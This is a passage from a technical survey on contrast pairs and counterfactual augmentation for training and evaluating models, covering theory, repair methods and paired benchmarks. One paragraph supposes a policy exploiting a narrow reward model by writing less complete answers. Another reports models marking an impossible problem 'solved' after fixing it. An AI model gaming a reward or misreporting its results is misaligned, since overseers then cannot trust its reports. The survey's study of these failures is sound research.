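Such a question puts both members of a contrast pair in one input, so the model can compare them directly, unlike the classifiers above. But the judge trained without pairs had fewer training examples, and the main comparison doesn't include a judge trained on an equal number of additional ordinary examples instead. On MNLI, that control removed the apparent advantage of edited data.

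## What edited pairs fail to teach, and proposed repairs

Training on edited film reviews made models more accurate on other kinds of text, but training on edited inference items worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace these mixed results to the parts of a text that editors leave unchanged. A sentence usually has several features that could decide its label, and an editor who changes as little as possible changes only one. The others appear in both members of the pair, with opposite labels, as an irrelevant word like "horror" does.

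In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns this entailment into a contradiction, as would changing "two" to "three". But a simple word-count classifier trained only on the eating/drinking pair gives zero weight to every word except the two verbs, so it can't use the number of children.

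### A linear model with an unedited feature

Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals yμ plus random noise of variance 1, where μ is that feature's signal strength. In the test data, valid features keep this relation to the label, while spurious features become pure noise.

Least-squares regression chooses weights that satisfy Cov(x,x)w = Cov(x,y). If μ now stands for the list of all the signal strengths, Cov(x,y) is μ and Cov(x,x) is I + μμᵀ, which gives

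w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²)

Without pairs, every feature therefore gets a weight in proportion to its signal, whether it is valid or spurious.

An edit shifts a feature by −2yμ, so that its average fits the opposite label. An unedited feature keeps its old value while the label flips, so over the original and the copy together, its correlation with the label and its covariance with the edited features are both zero. The regression therefore gives it no weight and weights the edited features as if they were the only ones. This is the right result for a spurious feature, but a valid feature that the editors didn't touch also gets no weight.

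Suppose a film review has three features: whether the reviewer recommends the film (signal 0.6), how flattering the adjectives are (0.8) and the genre (1.0). Only the genre is spurious. Editors flip the label solely by inserting or deleting "not" in the recommendation, and leave the adjectives as they were. The formula then gives these weights and test accuracies:

| Training data | Recommendation | Adjectives | Genre | Accuracy, genre uninformative | Accuracy, genre reversed |
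|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% | 50% |
| Pairs, both valid features edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Pairs, only "not" edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

The pairs remove the genre shortcut in both cases. But when the editors change only "not", the model also stops using the adjectives, its best evidence, and performs slightly worse than a model trained without pairs. If the genre clue reverses in the test data, so that horror films get the good reviews, training with even these narrow pairs works far better than training without them.

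Joshi and He also prove a general condition for narrow edits to do harm. It depends on a, the edited features' share of the squared signal of all the valid features, which is 0.36 in the example. According to their proof, if the valid and spurious features are equally strong overall, narrow pairs give a larger error than no pairs whenever a is below about 0.767. However, the proof omits the correlation that the label creates between edited and unedited valid features. Including it makes the error (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) for the model trained on narrow pairs, compared with 1/6 for the model trained without pairs. This lowers the threshold to 0.5, so narrow edits can still do harm, but in fewer cases than the paper states. Comparing accuracies instead of errors gives the same threshold.

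Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the same narrowing from Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method for separating two classes, and call it myopia. Their formula also puts the threshold at 0.5 under the same assumptions. They suggest that sentiment depends on relatively few valid features, so a small edit covers most of them, while inference depends on many. This would explain why pairs did better on film reviews.

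Weight decay can't make a model use valid features that the edits left unchanged. Once such a feature has no correlation with the label, any weight on it only adds to the penalty, so decay helps keep that weight at zero.

Editors cause a different problem when they flip every label by inserting "not". "Good" becomes "not good" and "bad" becomes "not bad", so "good", "bad" and "not" each appear equally often with both labels. A linear classifier on word counts can then learn nothing, because the label depends only on the combination of words, as in the exclusive-or task. A neural network can learn the combination, but the edits have removed every simpler clue that might have helped it start learning.

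### Training on one type of edit

To see whether real models narrow in this way, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of inference items by type, such as replacing words, inserting words or changing a quantifier ("many children" to "three children"). They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on pairs made with every type. The baseline was a similar number of ordinary items. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five different samples of the training data:

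| Trained on | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Words replaced | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Words inserted | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

The results of training on insertions fit the theory well. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on insertions and fell by 9.0 points on negation, though the negation test has only 80 items. Training on the other two types of edit did not lower accuracy on any test.

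This result is milder than the one in the main text, which is based on a single sample of the data. In that sample, training on replaced words lowered accuracy on all five other types by 3 to 6 points. The five-sample averages in the appendix reverse that finding, so the evidence that narrow edits do worse than ordinary data comes mostly from insertions.

The harm also shrinks when most of the training data is unedited. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits of one type, no model scored more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any test. The linear model would predict this, because unpaired originals keep the unedited valid features correlated with the label, but they also keep the spurious features correlated with it.

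Joshi and He repeated the experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 683 edits among 9,427 training examples. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it on replaced words from 65.8% to 63.2%. Training on replaced words helped with every type of edit, perhaps because replacing words covers many kinds of meaning. Accuracy on quantifiers, for example, rose from 61.0% to 70.8%.

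More varied edits should therefore help. Joshi and He kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, starting with insertions alone and ending with all the types. Accuracy on the more varied MNLI items rose as they added types.

Collecting more edits without more variety was less useful. Pairs beat ordinary items on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On question answering, adding more edits lowered the score on a different set of reading questions, and Joshi and He suspect the model overfitted to a few types of edit. The model's earlier training matters too. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with pairs and 59.7% with ordinary items, but RoBERTa, which had seen more text beforehand, scored 70.0% with pairs and 73.8% with ordinary items. A stronger model may already use the features that the edits reveal, in which case the pairs only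 hide other useful features from it.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Huang and colleagues had speculated that edited inference data strengthen the link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He confirmed this by counting how many hypotheses with a word such as "no" or "not" were labelled as contradictions. Most were in the original data, and the share was even higher in the edited data.

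They then tested models on items where the link between negation and contradiction is misleading. On MNLI items whose hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary items and 55.7% after training on pairs. On the negation test that Huang and colleagues had used, the accuracies were 57.5% and 49.6%, respectively.

The edits had a similar effect on word overlap. When over 90% of a hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the answer is usually entailment, and the edits made this pattern more common. An editor who must make a hypothesis true with few changes will often borrow words from the premise, so the instruction to edit minimally may create this clue. It is less clear whether this harmed the models, because those trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on a test designed to defeat the overlap shortcut.

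This problem is separate from the narrowing. A single edit can remove one shortcut, hide a valid feature and add a new shortcut.

### Adding a contrastive loss

One repair leaves the edits as they are and changes the training. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, put both members of each pair in the same batch and add a contrastive loss, which acts on the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. For a text i, another text p with the same label and the texts n with different labels, the loss is

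−log [ e^(s_ip/τ) / (e^(s_ip/τ) + Σ e^(s_in/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two texts' vectors, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Training lowers the loss by pulling texts with the same label together and pushing the others apart. The total loss is a weighted average of this loss and the usual classification loss.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a model can separate a text from its edited copy using only the edited feature, but needs more features to separate it from every other text with a different label. They support this by showing that all the features appear in the gradient of the contrastive loss.

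That doesn't prove that using more features lowers the loss, and a small example shows that using more can raise the loss. Suppose a review has a recommendation and flattering adjectives, so its vector is (1, 1). The batch contains another positive review (1, 1), the edited copy (−1, 1) and an ordinary negative review (−1, −1). With τ = 1, the contrastive loss is 0.41 if the model uses both features and 0.24 if it drops the adjectives. The adjectives help only when the recommendation doesn't separate some of the reviews, for instance because a reviewer never gives one. The evidence for the method is therefore its empirical results.

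The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy on kinds of text that it wasn't trained on, with equal amounts of training data:

| Training | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts, usual loss | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary texts and paraphrases, contrastive loss added | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Pairs, usual loss | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Pairs in the same batch, contrastive loss added | 89.9 | 66.8 |

Training on edited pairs with the usual loss gives slightly worse results on inference than training on ordinary data, as Huang and colleagues would expect, while PairCFR scores about two points higher than ordinary data. But most of the gain on sentiment comes from its contrastive loss, which works nearly as well when the edited pairs are replaced with paraphrases that keep their labels, made by translating texts into another language and back. The edited pairs themselves add about 0.6 points on sentiment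 and 0.9 on inference.

Putting both members of a pair in one batch takes little effort, and for RoBERTa it accounted for much of the improvement on inference. It raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.0% without any contrastive loss, although it slightly lowered accuracy with T5. Leaving neutral items out of the contrastive loss also helped, raising BERT's average on inference from 53.9% to 55.6%. Neutral hypotheses have little in common except that the premise doesn't settle whether they are true, so pulling their vectors together probably teaches the model nothing useful.

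The method also benefited from variety. Qiu and colleagues trained T5 with one to four edits of each inference item, and its average accuracy on other text rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so size is another possible cause. However, training on 20,000 ordinary items gave only 61.2%. Nearly all of that 3.3-point difference comes from a single test, on word overlap, and the two models were within 1.5 points of each other on MNLI.

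Fan and colleagues add two constraints. One favours features that predict the label equally well in the original and edited data, and the other keeps the model's internal vectors similar for the unedited parts of a pair. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9%.

### Balancing and compression

Vompa and Tammet name a different method as a forerunner of theirs. In *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Chang, Yang and colleagues classify opinions about one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the food or the service. In their restaurant data, the words "never had" usually come with a positive opinion, so a model may learn to rely on those words.

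To produce edits, they blank out 30% to 80% of a sentence and have T5-XXL, a language model with about 11 billion parameters, fill the gaps to suit a different label. They generate ten candidates per sentence and, for each new label, keep the one that a BERT classifier trained on the originals scores highest.

The training method builds on the information bottleneck, the principle that an internal vector z should keep as little information as possible about the input x while still predicting the label y. Writing I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, the aim is to minimise

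βI(x; z) − I(z; y)

where β sets the strength of the compression. Chang and colleagues apply this to an original text and an edited one at the same time. The two texts have the same aspect and the same label, so they aren't a contrast pair. For example, a positive comment about the food might go with a formerly negative comment about the food that T5 has made positive. A balancing term then penalises the model for giving the two texts different predictions. If "never had" raises the score of only one of them, the model can reduce the penalty by ignoring it.

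In ablation tests on five datasets, simply adding the generated edits to BERT's training data changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.4 points. Balancing and compression, with real examples in place of the edits, raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.4 points, and adding the edits raised it by another 0.6 to 2.0. So the edits helped more reliably when the training objective explicitly used them, much as in PairCFR. Chang and colleagues didn't test balancing and compression separately, so either could explain the gains.

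Vompa and Tammet adopt this work's balancing of original examples against opposite-label ones, but they do it through the data alone, with no balancing term in the loss. They also explain the benefit differently. In the information-bottleneck account, a model becomes robust because compression removes spurious information from its internal vectors. Vompa and Tammet's explanation is that the information can remain, but using it to separate a near-collision requires large weights, which regularisation discourages.

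The two accounts concern different norms. Chang and colleagues' compression term reduces in practice to a penalty on ‖z‖², the squared length of the internal vector, whereas Vompa and Tammet's argument is about the weight norm, ‖w‖. Shortening the vector doesn't necessarily compress it, since halving every z and doubling the final weights loses no information and leaves every prediction the same. This rescaling also makes the two members of a pair harder to separate in Vompa and Tammet's sense, because halving Δz doubles the weight norm needed for a given margin.

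Training a separate classifier, or probe, to predict the number of rules from a logic model's internal vectors could distinguish between the accounts. If compression explains the benefit of pairs, the rule count should be hard to recover after the model trains on them. If Vompa and Tammet are right, the count could still be easy to recover, but the model's answers shouldn't depend on it.

### Letting a language model revise the edit

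Language models often fail to change a label at the first attempt. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, therefore let the model try again. Their method, iFlip, works as follows:

1. A language model edits a text towards a target label.
2. A classifier labels the result. If it predicts the target, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and revises the edit, up to a fixed number of times.

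The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or a written critique from the language model. Stopping at the first success is important, because further revisions sometimes undid the change.

With OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, iFlip changed the classifier's prediction for 96% to 99% of film reviews, but for only 56% to 66% of inference items when it edited the premise. The researchers then trained classifiers on the originals with and without these edits. The ranges cover six kinds of feedback, and the inference columns are for edited hypotheses:

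| Training data | Film reviews | Human-edited reviews | Inference items | Human-edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Originals and human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Originals and iFlip edits | 87.9–93.1 | 71.1–90.9 | 37.5–44.1 | 33.8–36.9 |

On film reviews, training on the best machine edits helped as much as training on human edits. On natural language inference, machine edits helped little or not at all, while human edits helped a great deal. Accuracy on human-edited premises even fell, from 33.4% without the machine edits to between 27.0% and 33.0% with them. The training sets with edits were larger than the one without, so part of the gain on reviews may come from the extra data.

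A likely reason for the failure on inference is that iFlip checks the classifier's prediction instead of the true label. Suppose the classifier labels any hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction. An edit that adds "not" without changing the correct label will then pass the check and may enter the training data as a contradiction, which teaches the shortcut the pair should remove. Chang and colleagues run the same risk when they let a classifier trained on the original data choose among candidates. The risk is lower for film reviews, because an edit large enough to flip a sentiment classifier's prediction usually changes the sentiment too.

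Unreliable labels would matter even more in a reward model, whose scores guide another model's training by reinforcement learning. The closest case is the Qwen3-8B judge that Zangooei and colleagues trained on model-written pairs. Its higher scores on fixed test responses are encouraging, but reinforcement learning would be a harder test. If the pairs had differed only in correctness, for instance, the judge might ignore completeness, and the model in training could then write less and less complete answers without lowering its reward. Fixed test responses wouldn't reveal this, because nobody wrote them to exploit the judge.

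### Guessing the likely context

An editor can also leave a bias in place by interpreting each text in the most obvious way. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) proves this for edits that change a spurious feature and keep the label, the reverse of a contrast pair.

In their example, a model must predict whether a product review is helpful, which depends on its content and not on whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

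An editor receives a helpful review with a positive tone and must rewrite it as if the reviewer felt the opposite. There is a 90% chance that the reviewer is sincere and likes the product, so the editor always assumes this and writes a negative version. The model learns to treat positive and negative tones alike. But the training data lack the neutral version that a sarcastic reviewer would have written, so the model can still count a neutral tone for or against a review.

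Mouli and colleagues prove that editing under the most likely interpretation never removes more bias than editing under all of them, and generally removes less. They propose giving the editor several contexts or sampling one according to its probability. In this example, one positive review in ten would then get a neutral version.

The theorem doesn't cover edits that flip the label, but the habit it describes could easily cause the narrowing that Joshi and He found. A person asked to make a review negative will tend to do it in the most obvious way, and a language model that always returns its most probable edit would do the same thousands of times.

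### What a solver can and can't check

The r2 heuristic avoids some of these problems. Its labels come from forward chaining, so an edit can't pass by fooling a classifier. A definite clause also has only one meaning, so there is no context to guess, though rewriting the problems in ordinary prose could introduce ambiguity.

Using a solver doesn't make the edits varied, however. Whenever r2 makes an unprovable problem provable, it adds the last step of the proof, a rule that concludes the query, and never a missing fact or a rule from the middle of the chain. This is probably less harmful than the reliance on "not" by an editor of film reviews. A review's recommendation is evidence by itself, but a rule that concludes the query proves nothing unless its premises are provable, so the model still has to check the earlier steps.

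Nor does a correct label rule out shortcuts, since some correlations with provability remain in the edited RP problems.

But a solver makes both problems easier to fix than they are in ordinary text. In a provable problem with 35 rules, running forward chaining 35 times, leaving out a different rule each time, finds every rule whose removal alone flips the answer. A generator could then choose among these rules at random, or choose them to cancel correlations that remain in the data. Human editors have no such list, and a language model can suggest edits but can't guarantee their labels.

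## Testing models on pairs instead of single items

A set of contrast pairs that is too small or too narrow for training can still be useful for testing. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model answers both members correctly, is harder to raise with shortcuts than accuracy on single items.

In a yes-or-no task where the two members of each pair have opposite answers, a model that guesses on each item independently gets half of the items right but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that uses only features the two members share, such as the rule count in the wheel problem, must give both the same answer, so it also gets half of the items right but none of the pairs.

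Models with the same item accuracy can differ in pair accuracy. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes on the 200 items in 100 pairs, so its item accuracy is 80%. If every mistake falls in a different pair, the model fails 40 pairs and its pair accuracy is 60%. If the mistakes fall two to a pair, it fails only 20 pairs and its pair accuracy is 80%. In general, if item accuracy is *a*, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) to *a*. Independent mistakes would give *a*², or 64% here.

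The two extremes correspond to different faults. When the right answers are opposite, a model that gives the same answer twice gets one item in the pair wrong, and a model that reverses the two answers gets both wrong. The model with 60% of pairs right therefore repeated its answer in the other 40%. The model with 80% right always changed its answer, but reversed the two answers in 20% of pairs.

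Knowing the accuracy on originals (A₀) and on edited copies (A₁) separately narrows the possible range of pair accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove that pair accuracy lies between A₀ + A₁ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of A₀ and A₁. A model that gets 90% of the originals and 70% of the copies right averages 80%, but it can't get more than 70% of the pairs right.

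### Contrast sets

An early test of this kind was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2011. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the model must work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to ten existing language datasets, most of them edited by their own creators. An edit usually took one to three minutes. Some items received several edits, and a model passed a contrast set only if it answered the original and every edited version correctly. With one edit per item, the share of contrast sets passed is the same as pair accuracy.

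The models had trained on the original data and were among the best of their time, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. These are six of the ten results, in percent:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
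| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| What a prepositional phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

On film reviews, BERT's accuracies on the two halves of the pairs allow a pair accuracy between 78.0% and 84.2%. Its actual pair accuracy, 77.8%, is effectively the minimum, so in nearly every pair it failed, it gave both reviews the same label.

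The lowest score came from a parser, a program that works out sentence structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but almost never changed its analysis when the phrase changed. It seems to have relied on which word usually takes "with" and ignored the rest of the phrase.

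The edited items weren't much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested one another on four of the datasets and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in everyday cause-and-effect problems led people and language models to make similar mistakes.

### VisualFLIP

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take both images and text, using 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small difference between them changes the answer. The images may differ in the number of objects, a visible property such as a colour or a printed value, a position, or a rule, such as the angle of a mirror that redirects a laser beam.

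Computer programs drew 515 of the pairs. Each program starts from a list of objects, positions and values, changes one entry, calculates the answer for both versions and draws both images. The other 172 pairs start from MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. For these, a multimodal model lists the objects that matter, and people correct the list. The next step is to plan the smallest edit that changes the answer, such as changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. An image generator makes the edit, and people check every finished pair.

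Some picture problems can be solved from the text alone. To remove these from the MathVision set, Zhu and colleagues replaced each problem's whole image with noise and dropped the problems where this barely changed a model's answer probabilities.

Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, so a model can change its answer and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report a collapse rate. Among the pairs in which a model gets at least one image right, this is the share in which it gives the same answer to both. They tested 24 models in May 2026, and seven of the results, in percent, were:

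| Model | Single images right | Pairs right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3 | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 23.3 | 50.6 |

With 687 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The developers have since released stronger models. The models were also told not to write out their reasoning, and most ran with little hidden reasoning, so the scores may understate what they can do.

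The three columns together show how a model fails. Claude Opus 4.7 got exactly one image right in 28.6% of the pairs, which is twice the gap between its first two scores. The collapse rate implies that it repeated its answer in about 11% of all pairs, so in the other 17% or so it gave two different answers and one was wrong. GPT-4o got one image right in 47% of the pairs and repeated its answer in about 36%, so it failed mostly by not changing its answer after the edit.

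Kimi K2.6 failed most pairs, but it almost never did so by repeating an answer that was right for one of the two images. Its main difficulty seems to be solving the problems. Replies that ran out of space can also lower a model's collapse rate, because they count as wrong but never as repeats. Ranking the models by single images gives nearly the same order as ranking them by pairs, so here the pairs are more useful for diagnosing failures than for choosing the best model.

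Models repeated their answers most often when the edit was smallest. In a separate experiment on counting and position, the collapse rate fell as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant objects. This would be expected if a smaller difference needs more amplification, as in the bound on ‖w‖, but small changes to a picture are also harder to see.

The main test used a separate conversation for each image. When the second image followed the first in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus got 49.3% of the pairs right, down from 80.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed (77.1% to 76.6%). Some models apparently stick to their first answer, so anyone testing whether a model uses the evidence should present each item of a pair in its own conversation.

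### Recent tests on logic and engineering

*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) builds contrast pairs in modal logic, which deals with what is necessary or possible. Modal logic uses a collection of imagined worlds, some of which are accessible from others, and a statement is necessary in one world if it is true in every world accessible from it. The two problems in a pair have the same premises and conclusion, and differ only in a stated rule about which worlds are accessible from which. One version might say that access always works in both directions, and the other that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one. Automated provers confirmed that the conclusion follows under one rule but not the other.

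When answering directly, four of the five models got between 2.5% and 25.0% of 160 pairs right. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, got 65.0%, and many of its errors were answers in the wrong format. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer under both rules. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 88.1% on the same prompts. Written steps made a similar difference in the logic and parity experiments.

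Andrieu and Sileo also found a shortcut in their own design. In a larger set of 800 pairs, one member usually has a stricter condition than the other. A stricter condition, like an extra rule in a SimpleLogic problem, can add valid conclusions but can't remove any. If only one member of such a pair is valid, it must be the stricter one, so a model can do well by answering "yes" to strict conditions without reading the formula.

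In the 160 balanced pairs, neither condition is stricter, and each is valid in half of the pairs. A model that looks only at the condition therefore gets both members right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half. To show that it uses the formula, a model has to score above 50%, not just above 25%. Pairs block shortcuts that rely on what the two members share, but guarding against shortcuts that rely on the edited part requires this extra balancing.

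Models can also fall back on a fixed answer when deciding whether a question can be answered. *SILICA* (2026) asks models to translate from an invented language when the evidence determines the meaning, and to call the question underdetermined when it doesn't. Without written reasoning, the models followed one of two constant policies, and none got a complete group of related questions right.

The newest models do much better on a comparable engineering test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is solvable and the other is impossible because of one changed value or assumption, such as a load that would collapse the beam. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible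 problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rejection rate as low as about 89%.

A model that rejected everything would also get 30 out of 30 on the impossible problems, so the solvable problems matter just as much. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other models rarely rejected a solvable problem.

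The required answer format also affects what such a test measures. Between them, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". Someone who read only the reported status would think the models hadn't noticed the edit.

### Edits that should leave the answer alone

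Pairs with opposite answers test for excess invariance, so a model that changed its answer after every edit could do well on them. Pairs in which the edit keeps the answer expose this fault. Here is what three useless strategies would score, in percent, on a yes-or-no task with equally common answers. The last column requires a model to get an original right together with one edit of each kind:

| Strategy | Single items | Opposite-answer pairs | Same-answer pairs | Original and both edits |
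|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Always give the same answer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Guess, then reverse the answer after any edit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues ran this control on five models by making edits of the same size in parts of the image that don't affect the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the evidence may be instability.

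Small changes of wording can also change models' answers to mathematics problems. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed either the characters' names or the format of a number in 677 school problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one in 45.1% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%. Changing number formats had a larger effect than changing names in all three models. These models are small and old, but the result shows why the control is necessary. If Mistral-7B also changed its answer when the amount rose from $5 to $6, that would be weak evidence that it had followed the calculation.

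Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both kinds of edit to check for memorised answers. They selected school problems that a model could solve without writing any reasoning, then either changed one number, which should change the answer, or reworded the problem, which shouldn't. The model had ten attempts at each problem. On English problems, a model with 32 billion parameters still produced the old answer for 32% of the problems with a changed number, and solved 81% of the reworded ones. When it could write out its reasoning, these figures improved to 20% and 99%.

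The number test checks only whether the model repeats the old answer, so a model that gave a random new number would pass. Also checking whether the new answer is correct would make the test measure pair accuracy.

Average accuracy can hide instability, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Jiang and Zhai described the order of people in a queue and asked whether one person was in front of another. They reworded some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the reworded versions, but it got exactly one version right in 32.9% of the pairs. Similarly, in *perturber*, Tran (2026) found that swapping easily confused words had almost no effect on average accuracy but changed about fifty answers from each model.

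More reasoning helps here too. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers to 99.4% of the queue problems with up to 1,024 people. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a separate set of logic questions, GPT-5.4 answered both the original and the rewritten version correctly 91.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of rewriting.

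Jiang and Zhai also tested eight models on problems much like SimpleLogic, wording every rule in two ways, one with the premises first and one with the conclusion first. The models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. With four rules, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly 90.0% of the time. With 32 rules, this fell to 36.0%, and all eight models scored within four percentage points of chance on the original wording. Language models far larger than Vompa and Tammet's therefore also struggle with this kind of reasoning without written steps.

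Some of the disagreement between two versions may be random, since these models sample their answers and can reply differently to the same prompt. Jiang and Zhai could have measured this by asking each question twice, but they didn't do so for the logic problems.

### What can make a paired test misleading

A small edit can easily fail to have its intended effect. Liu and colleagues had another model check their number changes, and about 10% had left the answer the same. If every pair were scored as needing a new answer, a perfect model would fail those pairs and score about 90%. Wrong labels can also lower pair accuracy by up to twice as much as they lower item accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong, each in a different pair, a perfect model scores 95% on items but only 90% on pairs.

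*From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025) includes an example that shows how hard such errors can be to avoid in ordinary language. The premise is that some friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the edited hypothesis puts them on a forest trail. The label is "contradiction", but a mountain trail can run through a forest, so "neutral" seems more accurate.

Yang and Wang could be stricter because mechanics problems have answers that can be calculated. They solved every problem by two independent methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million. Edits that are supposed to preserve meaning also need checking. Tran used a language model to compare texts before and after such edits, and it rated the meaning as unchanged in only 67% of cases on average. Some of the failures occurred because the model wasn't suited to comparing structured data.

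Edits can also leave traces. An image generator may blur an edge, and human editors may have a recognisable style, as may have happened with the film reviews. A model can use these traces as a shortcut if they predict the answer, for instance when most originals are "yes" items and most edited copies are "no" items. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" originals prevents this.

Zhu and colleagues drew both images from scratch for most of their pairs, which avoids the traces. They checked the other pairs for traces only by eye. Using the same image generator for the answer-preserving edits would help, because a model that reacts to the generator's traces would then change its answer when it shouldn't.

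Another risk is choosing pairs because a particular model fails them. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 pairs but have only 5 failures in common. A test made from the first model's 20 failures would give it 0% and the second model 75%, although they are equally good. Gardner and colleagues therefore kept models out of the editing process, and Yang and Wang fixed their 30 pairs before running any model on them. Zhu and colleagues, however, removed pairs with "ceiling behavior", which presumably means pairs that were too easy for models, and they warn that using models to build the test may have affected the scores of related models.

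Even a well-made test loses much of its value once models train on the same kind of pair. Petrov trained a small language model on ordinary SNLI items, and it scored 74.9% on automatically edited ones. After further training on a fifth of the edited items, it scored 90.7% on the rest. The model may have become better at comparing sentences, or it may have learned patterns the editing program produces. The higher score doesn't show which, because the same program made the training and test items.

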